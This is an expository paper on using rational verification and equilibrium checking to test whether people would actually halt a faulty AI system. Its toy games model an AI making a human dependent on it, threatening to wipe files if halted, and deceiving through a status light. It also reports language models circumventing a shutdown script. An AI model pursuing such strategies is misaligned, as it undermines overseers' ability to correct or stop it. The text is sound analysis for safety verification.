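# Rational verification of human control: checking whether people would halt an AI system, not only whether they could

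## Background: games, temporal formulas and equilibrium checking

Rational verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that systems behave as their designers intend. It applies to systems with several decision-makers, each with its own goals, and checks whether a property holds in some or all of the outcomes that could arise if they all pursued those goals rationally. The decision-makers need not be programs. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) lists human users, ordinary code and autonomous robots as possible components.

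Rational verification could be used to check human control over an AI system. Older methods can prove that the people in charge have some way of halting the system. The proof holds even if the system persuades them never to halt it, because it covers only their options, not their choices. Rational verification adds a description of what those people want and uses it to work out what they would do. How much this adds depends on a few definitions, the earliest of which come from checking ordinary programs.

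### Model checking and temporal formulas

Model checking automatically checks whether a system meets a specification. An engineer first writes a finite model of the system, known as a Kripke structure. It has a set of states, a relation giving the states that can follow each state, and labels for the basic facts true in each state, such as "crash" or "door open". Every state has at least one successor. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it. The specification is a formula about runs, and the model checker determines whether it is true of the model. If it is false, most practical checkers also produce a counterexample.

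Infinite runs can model even machines that somebody will one day switch off. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, justifies them with the example of an automated dam that must meet every request for power, because the number of requests over the dam's lifetime is hard to bound. An infinite run can also represent a system that stops, since the system's final state can loop back to itself forever.

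The formulas usually come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- X ("next"): X green means that the light is green in the next state.
- F ("eventually"): F delivered means that the parcel arrives sooner or later.
- G ("always"): G ¬crash means that the system never enters a crash state.
- U ("until"): red U car means that the light stays red until a car comes, and that a car does come.

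The operators can be combined, so that G(request → F reply) means that a reply follows every request, with no limit on the delay. The formula GF reply means that replies occur infinitely often, since at every moment another one is still to come.

An LTL formula φ is true or false of a whole run ρ, and ρ ⊨ φ means that φ is true of ρ. A designer who wants a guarantee needs φ to hold on every run, and *From model checking to equilibrium checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) describes model checking as testing for this. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) instead defines it as testing whether φ holds on at least one run. Either test can be used to answer the other, because φ holds on every run exactly when ¬φ holds on none.

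### Concurrent games

A Kripke structure shows what can happen next, and a concurrent game also shows who decides it. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) defines such a game as having a set of positions, one of which is the start, and a set of players. Each player has a set of actions, and a rule fixes which of them are available at each position. A transition function takes the current position and one action from every player and returns the next position. The players choose simultaneously and independently. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player at a time has more than one action available.

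A strategy for a player is a function that maps each history, meaning a finite sequence of positions that might have occurred so far, to the action to take now. A strategy profile is one strategy for every player. If the strategies and the transition function are deterministic, a profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) fixes a single run, ρ(σ), so comparing profiles only requires comparing their runs.

Fisman and colleagues use the example of a peer-to-peer network with two agents. In the variant that Wooldridge and colleagues analyse, each agent either uploads or downloads at each step, but not both. An agent's download succeeds only if the other agent uploads at the same step. Each agent's goal is to download successfully infinitely often, and uploading does not in itself advance that goal. With d for "tries to download" and u for "tries to upload", agent 0's goal is GF(d₀ ∧ u₁) and agent 1's is GF(d₁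 ∧ u₀).

### What a group can force

An LTL formula is checked against all runs of a system. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, has separate quantifiers for "on all paths" and "on some path". *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a more general logic, ATL, whose quantifiers select the runs that are possible outcomes of a game. Its central operator is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a coalition (group) of players.

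Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, give the semantics of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ. Let F be a collective strategy for C, with one strategy for each member. Let out(q, F) be the set of all runs from state q in which the members of C follow F and everyone else acts arbitrarily. Then ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at q if and only if there is an F such that φ holds on every run in out(q, F). The existential quantifier over strategies comes before the universal quantifier over runs, so a single collective strategy has to work against every behaviour of the other agents.

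The two forms of model checking turn out to be the extreme cases. If C contains all the players, nobody remains to interfere, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on some run. If C is empty, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every run. The interesting cases lie in between. In the peer-to-peer network agent 0 alone cannot force GF(d₀ ∧ u₁), because agent 1 may never upload. The two agents together can. (Strictly, this formula belongs to the extension ATL*, since plain ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.)

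In *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023) distinguish LTL, which expresses how a system evolves, from ATL*, which expresses who can direct its evolution. They applied ATL* to networks of AI modules that train models locally and pass them to one another. One of their formulas expresses that an intruder can keep the quality of every module's model at or below a chosen threshold whenever sharing has taken place. They also required each agent's strategies to depend only on what the agent can observe in its own local state. Without some such restriction, an agent may count as having a strategy that depends on facts it cannot know.

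As *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) explains it, ATL's operator means that φ is sure to come true if the members of C follow the right strategies. It doesn't specify whether they will follow them. It also requires φ to hold against anything the players outside C could do, including things they have no reason to do.

### Correctness when the parts have different owners

Sometimes it is right to plan for the worst case. Brice gives the example of a hospital elevator, which should serve every floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the same button. But if we plan for a self-driving car as though all other drivers might conspire to kill its passenger, the best policy is to leave the car in the garage. A useful check of the car therefore has to assume that other drivers have their own goals.

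Wooldridge and colleagues go further and question what it means for a system to be correct. They argue that agents in a multi-agent system act for different owners, whose preferences need not agree, so there is no single specification for judging the whole system. Each agent has its own specification and is correct if it acts rationally to achieve the goals its owner has given it. They accept that an engineer could still treat the system as a collection of programs with open choices and run an ordinary model checker on it, but the answer would cover behaviours that no rational choices could produce.

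Wooldridge and colleagues use eBay as an example. The seller sets a deadline for bids, and many bidders wait until the last possible moment, a practice known as sniping. The auction rules permit both early and late bids, so a list of possible runs includes both and does not show that late bidding will be common. Predicting this requires also knowing what bidders want. Wooldridge and colleagues do not model the auction formally, so the example illustrates the point but does not test it.

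The argument is convincing about prediction but proves less than it seems to about standards. An operator or regulator can set a requirement for the whole system, whatever its parts are trying to do, such as the requirement that people halt a faulty AI system. The framework allows for this, because the problems that Wooldridge and colleagues go on to define still take a formula φ as input. The difference is in the set of runs on which φ has to hold.

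### Preferences and Nash equilibrium

To pick out that set, the model needs preferences. Wooldridge and colleagues give each player i a relation ≽ᵢ over runs, where ρ₁ ≽ᵢ ρ₂ means that i likes ρ₁ at least as much as ρ₂. The relation must be complete (any two runs are comparable), reflexive and transitive. Since there may be infinitely many runs, nobody can write such a relation out in full. The simplest shorthand gives each player a single temporal formula γᵢ as its goal:

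ρ₁ ≽ᵢ ρ₂ if and only if (ρ₂ ⊨ γᵢ implies ρ₁ ⊨ γᵢ).

A player with a dichotomous goal prefers every run on which the goal holds to every run on which it fails, and is otherwise indifferent. Finer schemes attach weights to several formulas or rank them in a list.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no single player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, σ is a Nash equilibrium if for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

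ρ(σ) ≽ᵢ ρ(σ₁, …, σ′ᵢ, …, σₙ).

When goals are dichotomous, players whose goals hold have nothing to gain by changing strategy. The equilibrium test therefore only has to check whether any player whose goal fails could have achieved it with a different strategy while the others kept theirs.

In the peer-to-peer network, no download ever succeeds if both agents always download. This profile is still an equilibrium, because neither agent can make the other upload. If both instead upload at the first step and then switch between downloading and uploading in time with each other, again no download succeeds. But agent 0 could succeed by downloading at the steps when agent 1 uploads, so this profile is not an equilibrium. If the agents alternate out of step, with one uploading while the other downloads, both reach their goals, so the profile is an equilibrium.

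This game has equilibria in which only one agent succeeds, although Wooldridge and colleagues write that in every equilibrium either both agents succeed or neither does. For example, if agent 0 always downloads and agent 1 always uploads, agent 0 succeeds at every step. Agent 1 never succeeds, but changing its strategy wouldn't help, because agent 0 never uploads. Agent 1 is therefore indifferent between continuing to upload and stopping, and the definition of equilibrium allows either.

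This affects how reliable an equilibrium is as a prediction. The 2016 paper argues that Nash equilibria are likely outcomes because moving away from one would leave some player worse off. But the definition only guarantees that a player who moves away does not gain, and that player may well lose nothing. Fisman and colleagues add that an equilibrium is stable only if each player expects the others to keep to it. They think this expectation is reasonable in some settings, such as when the engineers' association IEEE publishes a protocol and programmers assume that other programs will implement it too. A Nash equilibrium can also depend on threats that a player would have no interest in carrying out. A stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules these out.

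### The five decision problems

Wooldridge and colleagues state five yes-or-no problems about a multi-agent system M, which consists of the agents and their preferences. NE(M) is the set of M's Nash equilibria.

- **Model Checking**: is there any strategy profile σ with ρ(σ) ⊨ φ? Preferences play no part.
- **E-Nash**: is there a σ in NE(M) with ρ(σ) ⊨ φ?
- **A-Nash**: does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ hold for every σ in NE(M)?
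- **Non-Emptiness**: does M have any Nash equilibrium at all?
- **Is-NE**: is a particular given profile σ in NE(M)? Here the strategies need a finite description, for example as finite-state machines that output actions.

Several of these problems are closely related. The answer to A-Nash for φ is yes exactly when the answer to E-Nash for ¬φ is no. Non-Emptiness is E-Nash with a formula that is true of every run, so a fast method for E-Nash would also solve Non-Emptiness quickly.

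Non-Emptiness also helps in interpreting A-Nash, because a positive answer to A-Nash is informative only if at least one equilibrium exists. If a game has none, every formula holds "in all equilibria", including formulas that contradict each other. For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin in the first round, and one wants the sides to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever deterministic strategies they adopt, the loser could have won by showing the other side, so the game has no equilibrium in such strategies.

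The table lists the three main questions and their answers for the property "agent 0 downloads successfully infinitely often" in the peer-to-peer network.

| Question | Formal version | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen? | Some strategy profile gives a run with φ (Model Checking) | Yes |
| Can the group force it? | Some strategy of C secures φ against every behaviour of the rest (⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ) | No for agent 0 alone, yes for both agents together |
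| Does it happen when players pursue their goals? | φ holds in some Nash equilibrium (E-Nash) or in every one (A-Nash) | E-Nash yes, A-Nash no |

### Origins

The idea of limiting a logic of ability to reasonable strategies is older than the name "rational verification". Bulling, Jamroga and Dix published on the temporal properties of rational play in 2008. ATLES, an extension of ATL, has formulas that fix some players' strategies and express what the others can then achieve. Yadav and Sardina built on it for belief-desire-intention software agents, which act by picking plans from a library to suit their goals and beliefs. They use "rational" in a different sense, which does not involve equilibrium. A strategy counts as rational if the agent's own plans, goals and beliefs could produce it.

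Yadav and Sardina give the example of a contest for a piece of gold. The first player can physically reach the gold before the opponent and carry it to the depot, so under ordinary ATL the player has a winning strategy. But if the plan library contains no plans for picking up gold, the opponent may win. They propose detecting such cases with a formula that compares what a coalition could physically do with what it can do given its know-how and motivation.

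The game-theoretic line started from synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. Traditional synthesis assumes a hostile environment. Fisman and colleagues introduced rational synthesis, which replaces that environment with agents that have their own objectives. It takes a temporal formula for the system and one for each agent, and produces a system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The resulting run satisfies the system's formula, and no agent has an incentive to depart from its suggested strategy. In their version of the peer-to-peer network, an agent may upload and download at the same step. Agent 0 announces that it will upload at the first step and then copy whatever agent 1 did at the previous step. Agent 1 can then secure its own downloads only by uploading again and again, so agent 0 gets what it could not have forced by itself.

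Later work split the problem into two variants, which *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) describes. In the cooperative variant, the designer can tell the agents how to behave, provided that the suggested behavior is an equilibrium. In the non-cooperative variant, the agents may settle on any equilibrium, so the system has to work under all of them. E-Nash and A-Nash differ in the same way.

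Iterated Boolean games, which Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge developed in 2015, are a simple model for verification. Each player controls some true-or-false variables, sets them afresh in each of infinitely many rounds, and has an LTL formula as its goal. The three researchers found this model rather far from real programming languages, and in their 2017 article they moved to Reactive Modules, a language already used in practical model checkers. The EVE tool, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), takes models in a simplified form of that language, with an LTL goal for each agent, and solves both the E-Nash and A-Nash problems.

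## Writing the halting requirement, and what an ability formula leaves out

E-Nash and A-Nash both test a formula, so anyone checking an AI system must first write down what "people halt it when they should" means. Laws and bills on the subject mostly require something weaker, that a way to halt the system exists. The EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. In the United States, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In late November Lieu was still trying to get the bill through the outgoing Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

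In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) objects that having a switch guarantees very little. Perez notes that the AI Act's duty to build a stop button comes with no rule about pressing it. The Act does oblige organisations using such systems to suspend them when they have reason to suspect a risk, but it doesn't specify who gives the order or on what evidence. One of Perez's examples doesn't involve AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Any of those riders could have stopped the escalator, so a formula expressing that ability would have been true throughout.

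### The fault game

Nobody had given the riders a reason to leave the button alone, but an AI system might give its users one. The fault game is an invented example, small enough to check by hand, with two players, an AI and a human. The AI moves first and either acts plainly (p) or makes the human depend on it (m), for instance by taking over a task until nobody else can do it. A fault is then present, and the human either halts the system or lets it continue. Both outcomes are permanent.

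| Run | Human's payoff | AI's payoff | Does the system halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, then halt | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| p, then continue | −10 | 1 | No |
| m, then halt | −4 | 0 | Yes |
| m, then continue | −2 | 1 | No |

After p, a faulty system does the human serious harm, and the human loses nothing by halting it. After m, the AI's service makes up for most of the harm, and halting means losing the service. The AI always prefers to continue. The move m is a simple version of a worry in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which argues that once AI-mediated activity has spread through infrastructure and institutions, control can become difficult even while shutdown remains possible.

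As a concurrent game, this has seven states: the start, two states where the human decides, and four final states that loop back to themselves. The label "fault" is true in the two decision states, and "halted" is true in the two final states that follow a halt.

### Why the ability formula passes

The natural ability formula for halting is

AG(fault → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F halted).

The prefix AG comes from CTL and means "in every state that the system can reach". *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) points out that CTL's quantifier A is the same as ATL's ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. The whole formula therefore belongs to plain ATL, and we check it state by state.

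1. At the start there is no fault, so the implication is true.
2. After p there is a fault, and the human has the strategy "halt". The AI has no moves left, so only one run is consistent with this strategy, and its next state is a halted one. The implication is true.
3. After m the human has the same strategy, with the same effect. Halting now costs the human 4, but the set of consistent runs depends only on the transitions. The implication is true again.
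4. In the four final states "fault" is false, so the implication is true there too.

The formula therefore holds. (Step 4 depends on how we use the label. If "fault" stayed true after the human chose to continue, the formula would fail there, but only because the game gives the human no second chance. In this game "fault" marks the moment of decision.)

A human with these payoffs halts the system after p, because halting gives 0 and continuing gives −10. After m, halting gives −4 and continuing gives −2, so the human continues and the faulty system runs forever. The ability formula is true in both cases.

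This happens because ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ quantifies over all of the human's strategies. ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F halted is true if at least one of them leads to a halt, even one that the human would never choose. Nothing in the model could rule that strategy out. The input to *ATL\*AS*, a recent model checker for ATL\* by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), cannot specify preferences. Changing the −4 in the fault game to −400 or +400 would not change the truth value of any ATL formula over these labels.

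Adding more ability formulas doesn't help, for the same reason. Kurpiewski and colleagues observe that designers can often express safety as the inability of hostile parties to disrupt a system. In the fault game, that gives ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬halted, meaning the AI has no strategy that guarantees the system never halts. This formula is also true, because the human could halt after either move.

One remedy is to quantify only over strategies that are not dominated. A strategy is dominated if the player has another that gives a strictly better result whatever the others do. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) adds preferences to the model and introduces an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ that quantifies in this way. After m, "continue" dominates "halt", so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗF halted is false there and AG(fault → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗF halted) correctly fails.

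The position of the operator matters, though. At the start of the game, the strategy "halt after either move" is not dominated, because no other strategy beats it against p. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗF halted would therefore pass a check made only at the start. The operator is also still existential, so if halting and continuing after m were equally good for the human, neither would dominate the other, and the formula would hold even for a human who always continued.

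### A requirement on the run

The halting requirement leaves out strategies altogether:

G(fault → F halted).

In the fault game, this LTL formula is true of the two runs that end in a halt and false of the two in which the human continues. It therefore distinguishes what the human does after p from what the same human does after m.

The halting requirement would be too strict if it had to hold on every run, because in one possible run the human continues after p for no reason and loses 10. Almost any system that leaves the decision to a person would fail such a test. The requirement becomes useful once it is limited to certain runs, and rational verification limits them by making an assumption about who acts rationally and which equilibria count.

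The formula also has no deadline. The escalator in Somerville eventually stopped, so its run satisfies G(fault → F halted). Where delay is dangerous, the requirement needs a deadline, such as G(fault → (X halted ∨ XX halted)) for a halt within two steps. The deadline makes no difference in the fault game because the human decides only once.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The halting requirement covers everything from the fault to the halt in one step. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, divide the problem into parts that can fail separately. Their running example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some people value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to shut down by shaping the conversation. It can also influence whether a request has any effect,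 for example by opening a new chat window and carrying on.

In their model the AI first makes a decision D₁. The human then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The AI responds with a second decision D₂, and S = 0 means that the system and any subagents it has created really do shut down. U is the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. The AI's policy π fixes both of its decisions, and the policy is beneficial if E^π[U] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

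- Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If we set the request to "shut down", the system certainly shuts down. The "do" means that this has to hold even where the human would not in fact have made the request.
- Vigilance: if E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then H = 0. Here pa^H is everything the human can observe when deciding, and U_{S=0} is the utility that would result from a shutdown. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it has the higher expected utility. The policy must ensure this with probability one.
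- Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level.

A policy that meets all three is "shutdown instructable". Caution is needed because an AI could obey every request and keep the human vigilant, yet still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant human need not halt a system if halting it would do more harm than leaving it running.

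Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Let A be the set of observations for which shutdown has the higher expected utility. For observations in A, vigilance means that the human requests shutdown and obedience means that the system shuts down, so the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown. For observations outside A, the human's expected utility is at least that of shutdown, by the definition of A. Averaging over all observations gives E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

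We can apply the three conditions to the fault game by treating the human's "halt" as the request.

| Condition | Matching part of a specification | AI plays p | AI plays m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | G(request → F halted), on every run | Holds | Holds |
| Vigilance | G(halting needed → F request), on the runs the human would choose | Holds | Holds |
| Caution | A lower bound of 0 on the human's payoff after a halt | Holds (0) | Fails (−4) |

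Ordinary model checking can check obedience, because obedience concerns how the machine responds to a request, whoever makes it. Vigilance is the part that requires preferences to check, because it depends on what the human chooses. Caution is a condition on payoffs and has no temporal formula unless the modeller adds a label for states that are bad for the human.

Vigilance holds after m because the definition compares expected utilities, and once the human depends on the AI, continuing is the better option. The halting requirement fails on the same run because the fault is still present, even if halting would now leave the human worse off. A checker who replaced "fault" with "halting would benefit the human now" would therefore approve the run in which the AI makes itself indispensable, unless the specification also included caution. Keeping a fixed label for the fault avoids this, but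 it means that meeting the requirement will sometimes involve a halt that hurts the person who orders it.

The halting requirement is weaker in another way, because it doesn't specify who does the halting. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what the user asks, yet works out the user's real values and shuts down whenever it should. They call such a policy "shutdown aligned", and it would satisfy a formula that only required the system to halt when needed. But if the user's values change so that the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, the policy's expected utility is −1, while shutdown would give 0. A designer who wants people to be in control, not just a system that stops at the right times, should also check obedience.

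A policy can meet all three conditions and still involve some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the overall effect is good enough, a vigilant human does not ask for shutdown, so the policy can pass.

A milder version of their chatbot already exists. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used a language model to play the user and recorded 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In 37% of cases the reply used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger rather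 than enjoyment. Users could close the app at any moment, so an ability formula for leaving would have been true throughout. However, these tactics do not penalise leaving as m does, and modelling them requires some account of the user's beliefs and feelings.

### Needed in fact, or on the human's information

Carey and Everitt judge vigilance by what the human can observe, while the label "fault" in the halting requirement refers to an actual fault. In the fault game, what the human observes matches the facts, because the human knows that there is a fault. The two can differ if the human has only a status light to go by.

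Suppose the AI has acted plainly, and continuing is worth −10 to the human if there is a fault and +1 if there isn't. Halting is worth 0. When the light is green, the chance of a fault is 5%. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45, so a vigilant human continues. In the 5% of green-light cases where there is a fault, the halting requirement fails even though the human has made no mistake.

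When the light is amber, the chance of a fault is 20%. Continuing now has an expected value of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, so a vigilant human halts. In four out of five cases there is no fault, and a human who ignored the amber light in one of those cases would violate vigilance but not the halting requirement. With these payoffs, a vigilant human halts whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 in 11.

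A specification can express both standards with two labels. G(fault → F halted) tests whether the system halts when it actually should, and G(amber → F halted) tests whether it halts when the evidence warrants it. If the first fails and the second holds, the problem is in the warning light, and changing the human's incentives to act on the light would not fix it. A safety check should use the first formula, because the actual fault does the damage. But a prediction of what the human will do has to start from the light, and an AI that controls the light can exploit this difference by deceiving the human.

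Vigilance alone doesn't require good information. As Carey and Everitt note, a human who always requests shutdown is vigilant whatever they know. Better information lets them be vigilant with fewer requests. The ability formula can also hold when information is poor, even if we let strategies depend only on the light, because "always halt" is still available and still works. But the human has no strategy that halts the faulty systems and leaves the others running.

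### What ability formulas do detect

The ability formula is still useful. Suppose the AI has a third opening move, b, which disconnects the switch. After b there is a fault, but "halt" and "continue" both lead to a state in which the system keeps running. The human has no strategy that reaches a halted state, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F halted is false after b, and AG(fault → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F halted) is false for the whole game. The path from the start through b is a counterexample that an engineer can examine. The formula fails even if the AI has no reason to play b, which is a considerable advantage when nobody is sure what the AI's goals are.

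Interference of this kind has happened in experiments. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the script and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doubts that this shows much about catastrophic cases, partly because the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when researchers at Google DeepMind told them how to shut themselves down. The frequency of interference doesn't affect whether an ability formula holds. The check fails if the model of the system includes an action that defeats the script and leaves people no other way to stop the system.

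Thorstad also restates the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" system, meaning one that accepts correction. Such a system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, repair safety measures that break, preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes, and not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Ability formulas are well suited to the third condition and can cover much of the first two, but they fail to capture manipulation that removes none of people's options.

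Whether the ability formula holds does not depend on the human's goals or payoffs. If it does not hold, the human cannot guarantee a halt, although the AI might still shut itself down. A prediction based on payoffs, however, can fail if the modeller misjudges a payoff. Suppose that the modeller has overestimated how much the human depends on the AI, and that the payoff for halting after m is really −1, not −4. The human would then prefer halting to continuing (−2), so the prediction that they would continue would be wrong.

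## Choosing who is assumed rational and which equilibria count

Limiting the halting requirement to rational runs means deciding which players to treat as rational and which of the resulting equilibria to include. In the fault game, these decisions can reverse the verdict without any change to the payoffs or the formula.

### The equilibria of the fault game

The AI has two strategies, p and m. The human has four, because a strategy must give a response to both of the AI's moves, including the one the AI doesn't make. This makes eight strategy profiles. Each cell of the table gives the human's payoff, then the AI's, and shows whether either player would gain by changing strategy alone.

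| Human's strategy | AI plays p | AI plays m |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after either move | (0, 0). Nash equilibrium: the system halts | (−4, 0). The human would gain by continuing |
| Halt after p, continue after m | (0, 0). The AI would gain by playing m | (−2, 1). Nash equilibrium: the system keeps running |
| Continue after p, halt after m | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting | (−4, 0). Either player would gain by changing |
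| Continue after either move | (−10, 1). The human would gain by halting | (−2, 1). Nash equilibrium: the system keeps running |

There are three Nash equilibria. In one of them, the AI plays p and the human would halt after either move, so the AI gains nothing by switching to m. The run ends in a halt, so the requirement G(fault → F halted) holds. In the other two, the AI plays m, the human continues, and the requirement fails. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes and the answer to A-Nash is no. Allowing the players to choose at random adds equilibria, but in all the new ones the AI plays m and the human continues.

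### Threats that nobody would carry out

The safe equilibrium depends on the human's plan to halt after m. If the AI played m, the human would do better by continuing and would drop the plan. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it compares whole runs. As long as the AI plays p, the plan for m is never used, and the human gains nothing by changing it.

Brice gives a more everyday example, in which cars enter and leave a car park through a gap too narrow for two, and a protocol settles who goes first. Suppose the protocol adds that if any car goes out of turn, all the others will stop for good. No driver would then gain by going out of turn, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But this is what game theorists call a non-credible threat, because the other drivers want to reach their destinations too and wouldn't stay stopped forever.

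Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes such threats by requiring the profile to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. The fault game is short enough to solve by working backwards from the last decision. The human halts after p and continues after m, so the AI expects 0 from p and 1 from m, and it plays m.

This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it violates the requirement. If we count only subgame-perfect equilibria, the answer is no even to the weaker question of whether the system halts in at least one of them. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria with a game of the same structure, where one player moves and the other responds. The game has two Nash equilibria, only one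 of which is subgame-perfect.

The human in the fault game would be better off if the threat were real. If the human were certain to halt after m, the AI would have no reason to play m, and the human could get 0 instead of −2.

Subgame perfection also assumes that the AI would drop any threat that was not worth carrying out, and this may be wrong. In a different game, the AI system is already faulty and the human moves first. Letting it continue gives the human −10 and the AI 1. If the human orders a halt, the AI can either shut down cleanly, which gives both players 0, or wipe the human's files as it shuts down, which gives the human −20 and the AI −1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the AI would shut down cleanly, so the human halts it and the requirement holds. In another Nash equilibrium, the AI would wipe the files if halted, so the human lets the faulty system run.

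The better prediction of the two depends on how the AI makes decisions. If training has produced a policy that always wipes the files, the AI will carry out the threat whether or not it is worthwhile at the time. The human then does better by leaving the system running, even though a check limited to subgame-perfect equilibria would have passed the system. The case for ignoring non-credible threats is strongest for players who decide afresh at each point, as people often do but a trained policy may not.

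### Which question supports a safety claim

If the answer to E-Nash is yes, the people and the AI could settle into a safe pattern that none of them would gain by abandoning on their own. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) describes E-Nash as the most fundamental problem in the framework. E-Nash suits a designer who can tell all the players which equilibrium to follow, as in the cooperative variant of rational synthesis. Someone certifying an AI system usually can't do that. In the fault game, the AI moves first and gets 0 in the safe equilibrium and 1 in the others. Accepting a yes answer to E-Nash as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake made with the ability formula, which was to treat one good possibility as an assurance about what will happen.

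A safety claim therefore needs a universal question, such as A-Nash. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a system that passes A-Nash also passes the version restricted to subgame-perfect equilibria. The reverse isn't true, as the file-wiping game shows. A-Nash can raise false alarms by failing a system over a bad equilibrium that rests on an empty threat. But an engineer can then examine that equilibrium and judge whether the player would carry out the threat, whereas nobody has a reason to investigate when a narrower check wrongly passes a system.

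A system can pass A-Nash. Suppose the human loses only 1 by halting after m, as in the misjudged-payoff case above. Halting is then the better choice after both m and p. The game has two Nash equilibria, one for each AI move, and in both the human would halt after either move. So the AI gets 0 whatever it does, and the answer to A-Nash is yes.

Another approach keeps only the better equilibria. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, considers only deterministic Nash equilibria that meet a condition on social welfare or on Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for everyone else. If welfare in the original fault game is the sum of the two payoffs, the safe equilibrium scores 0 and the other two score −1. A checker who kept only the highest-scoring equilibrium would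 pass the system because of the human's empty threat. Pareto optimality would keep all three equilibria, since the human prefers the safe one and the AI prefers the others. Filters like these make sense for a designer who is choosing an equilibrium for the players, but an AI need not follow the one with the highest total.

### Fixing the AI's policy

All these checks use the AI's payoffs, which the modeller may not know. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*, by Brice, Jean-François Raskin and Marie van den Bogaard, points out that it may be impossible to produce a working model of how a human behaves, but easier to identify the human's broad objectives. The reverse can be true of an AI, because its developer has the program and can limit what it does, but may not know what goals training has given it. This suggests describing the human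 by a goal and the AI by a policy.

The fixed-policy check does this. In Brice's terms, Leader is the player whose policy is given. A profile is a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium if no player other than Leader would gain by changing strategy alone. It is a Leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium if this remains true after every history compatible with Leader's strategy. The check takes Leader's policy and a threshold t, and tests whether Leader's payoff is above t in every such equilibrium.

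Leader's payoff encodes the specification and need not reflect what the AI wants. To check the halting requirement, we give Leader 1 on runs where G(fault → F halted) holds and 0 on all others, and set t to 0. In the fault game, the policy "play p" passes because the human's best response is to halt, while "play m" fails because the human's best response is to continue. In the file-wiping game, a policy of always wiping the files fails because we treat the AI's threat as fixed, and the human's best response is then to leave the system running.

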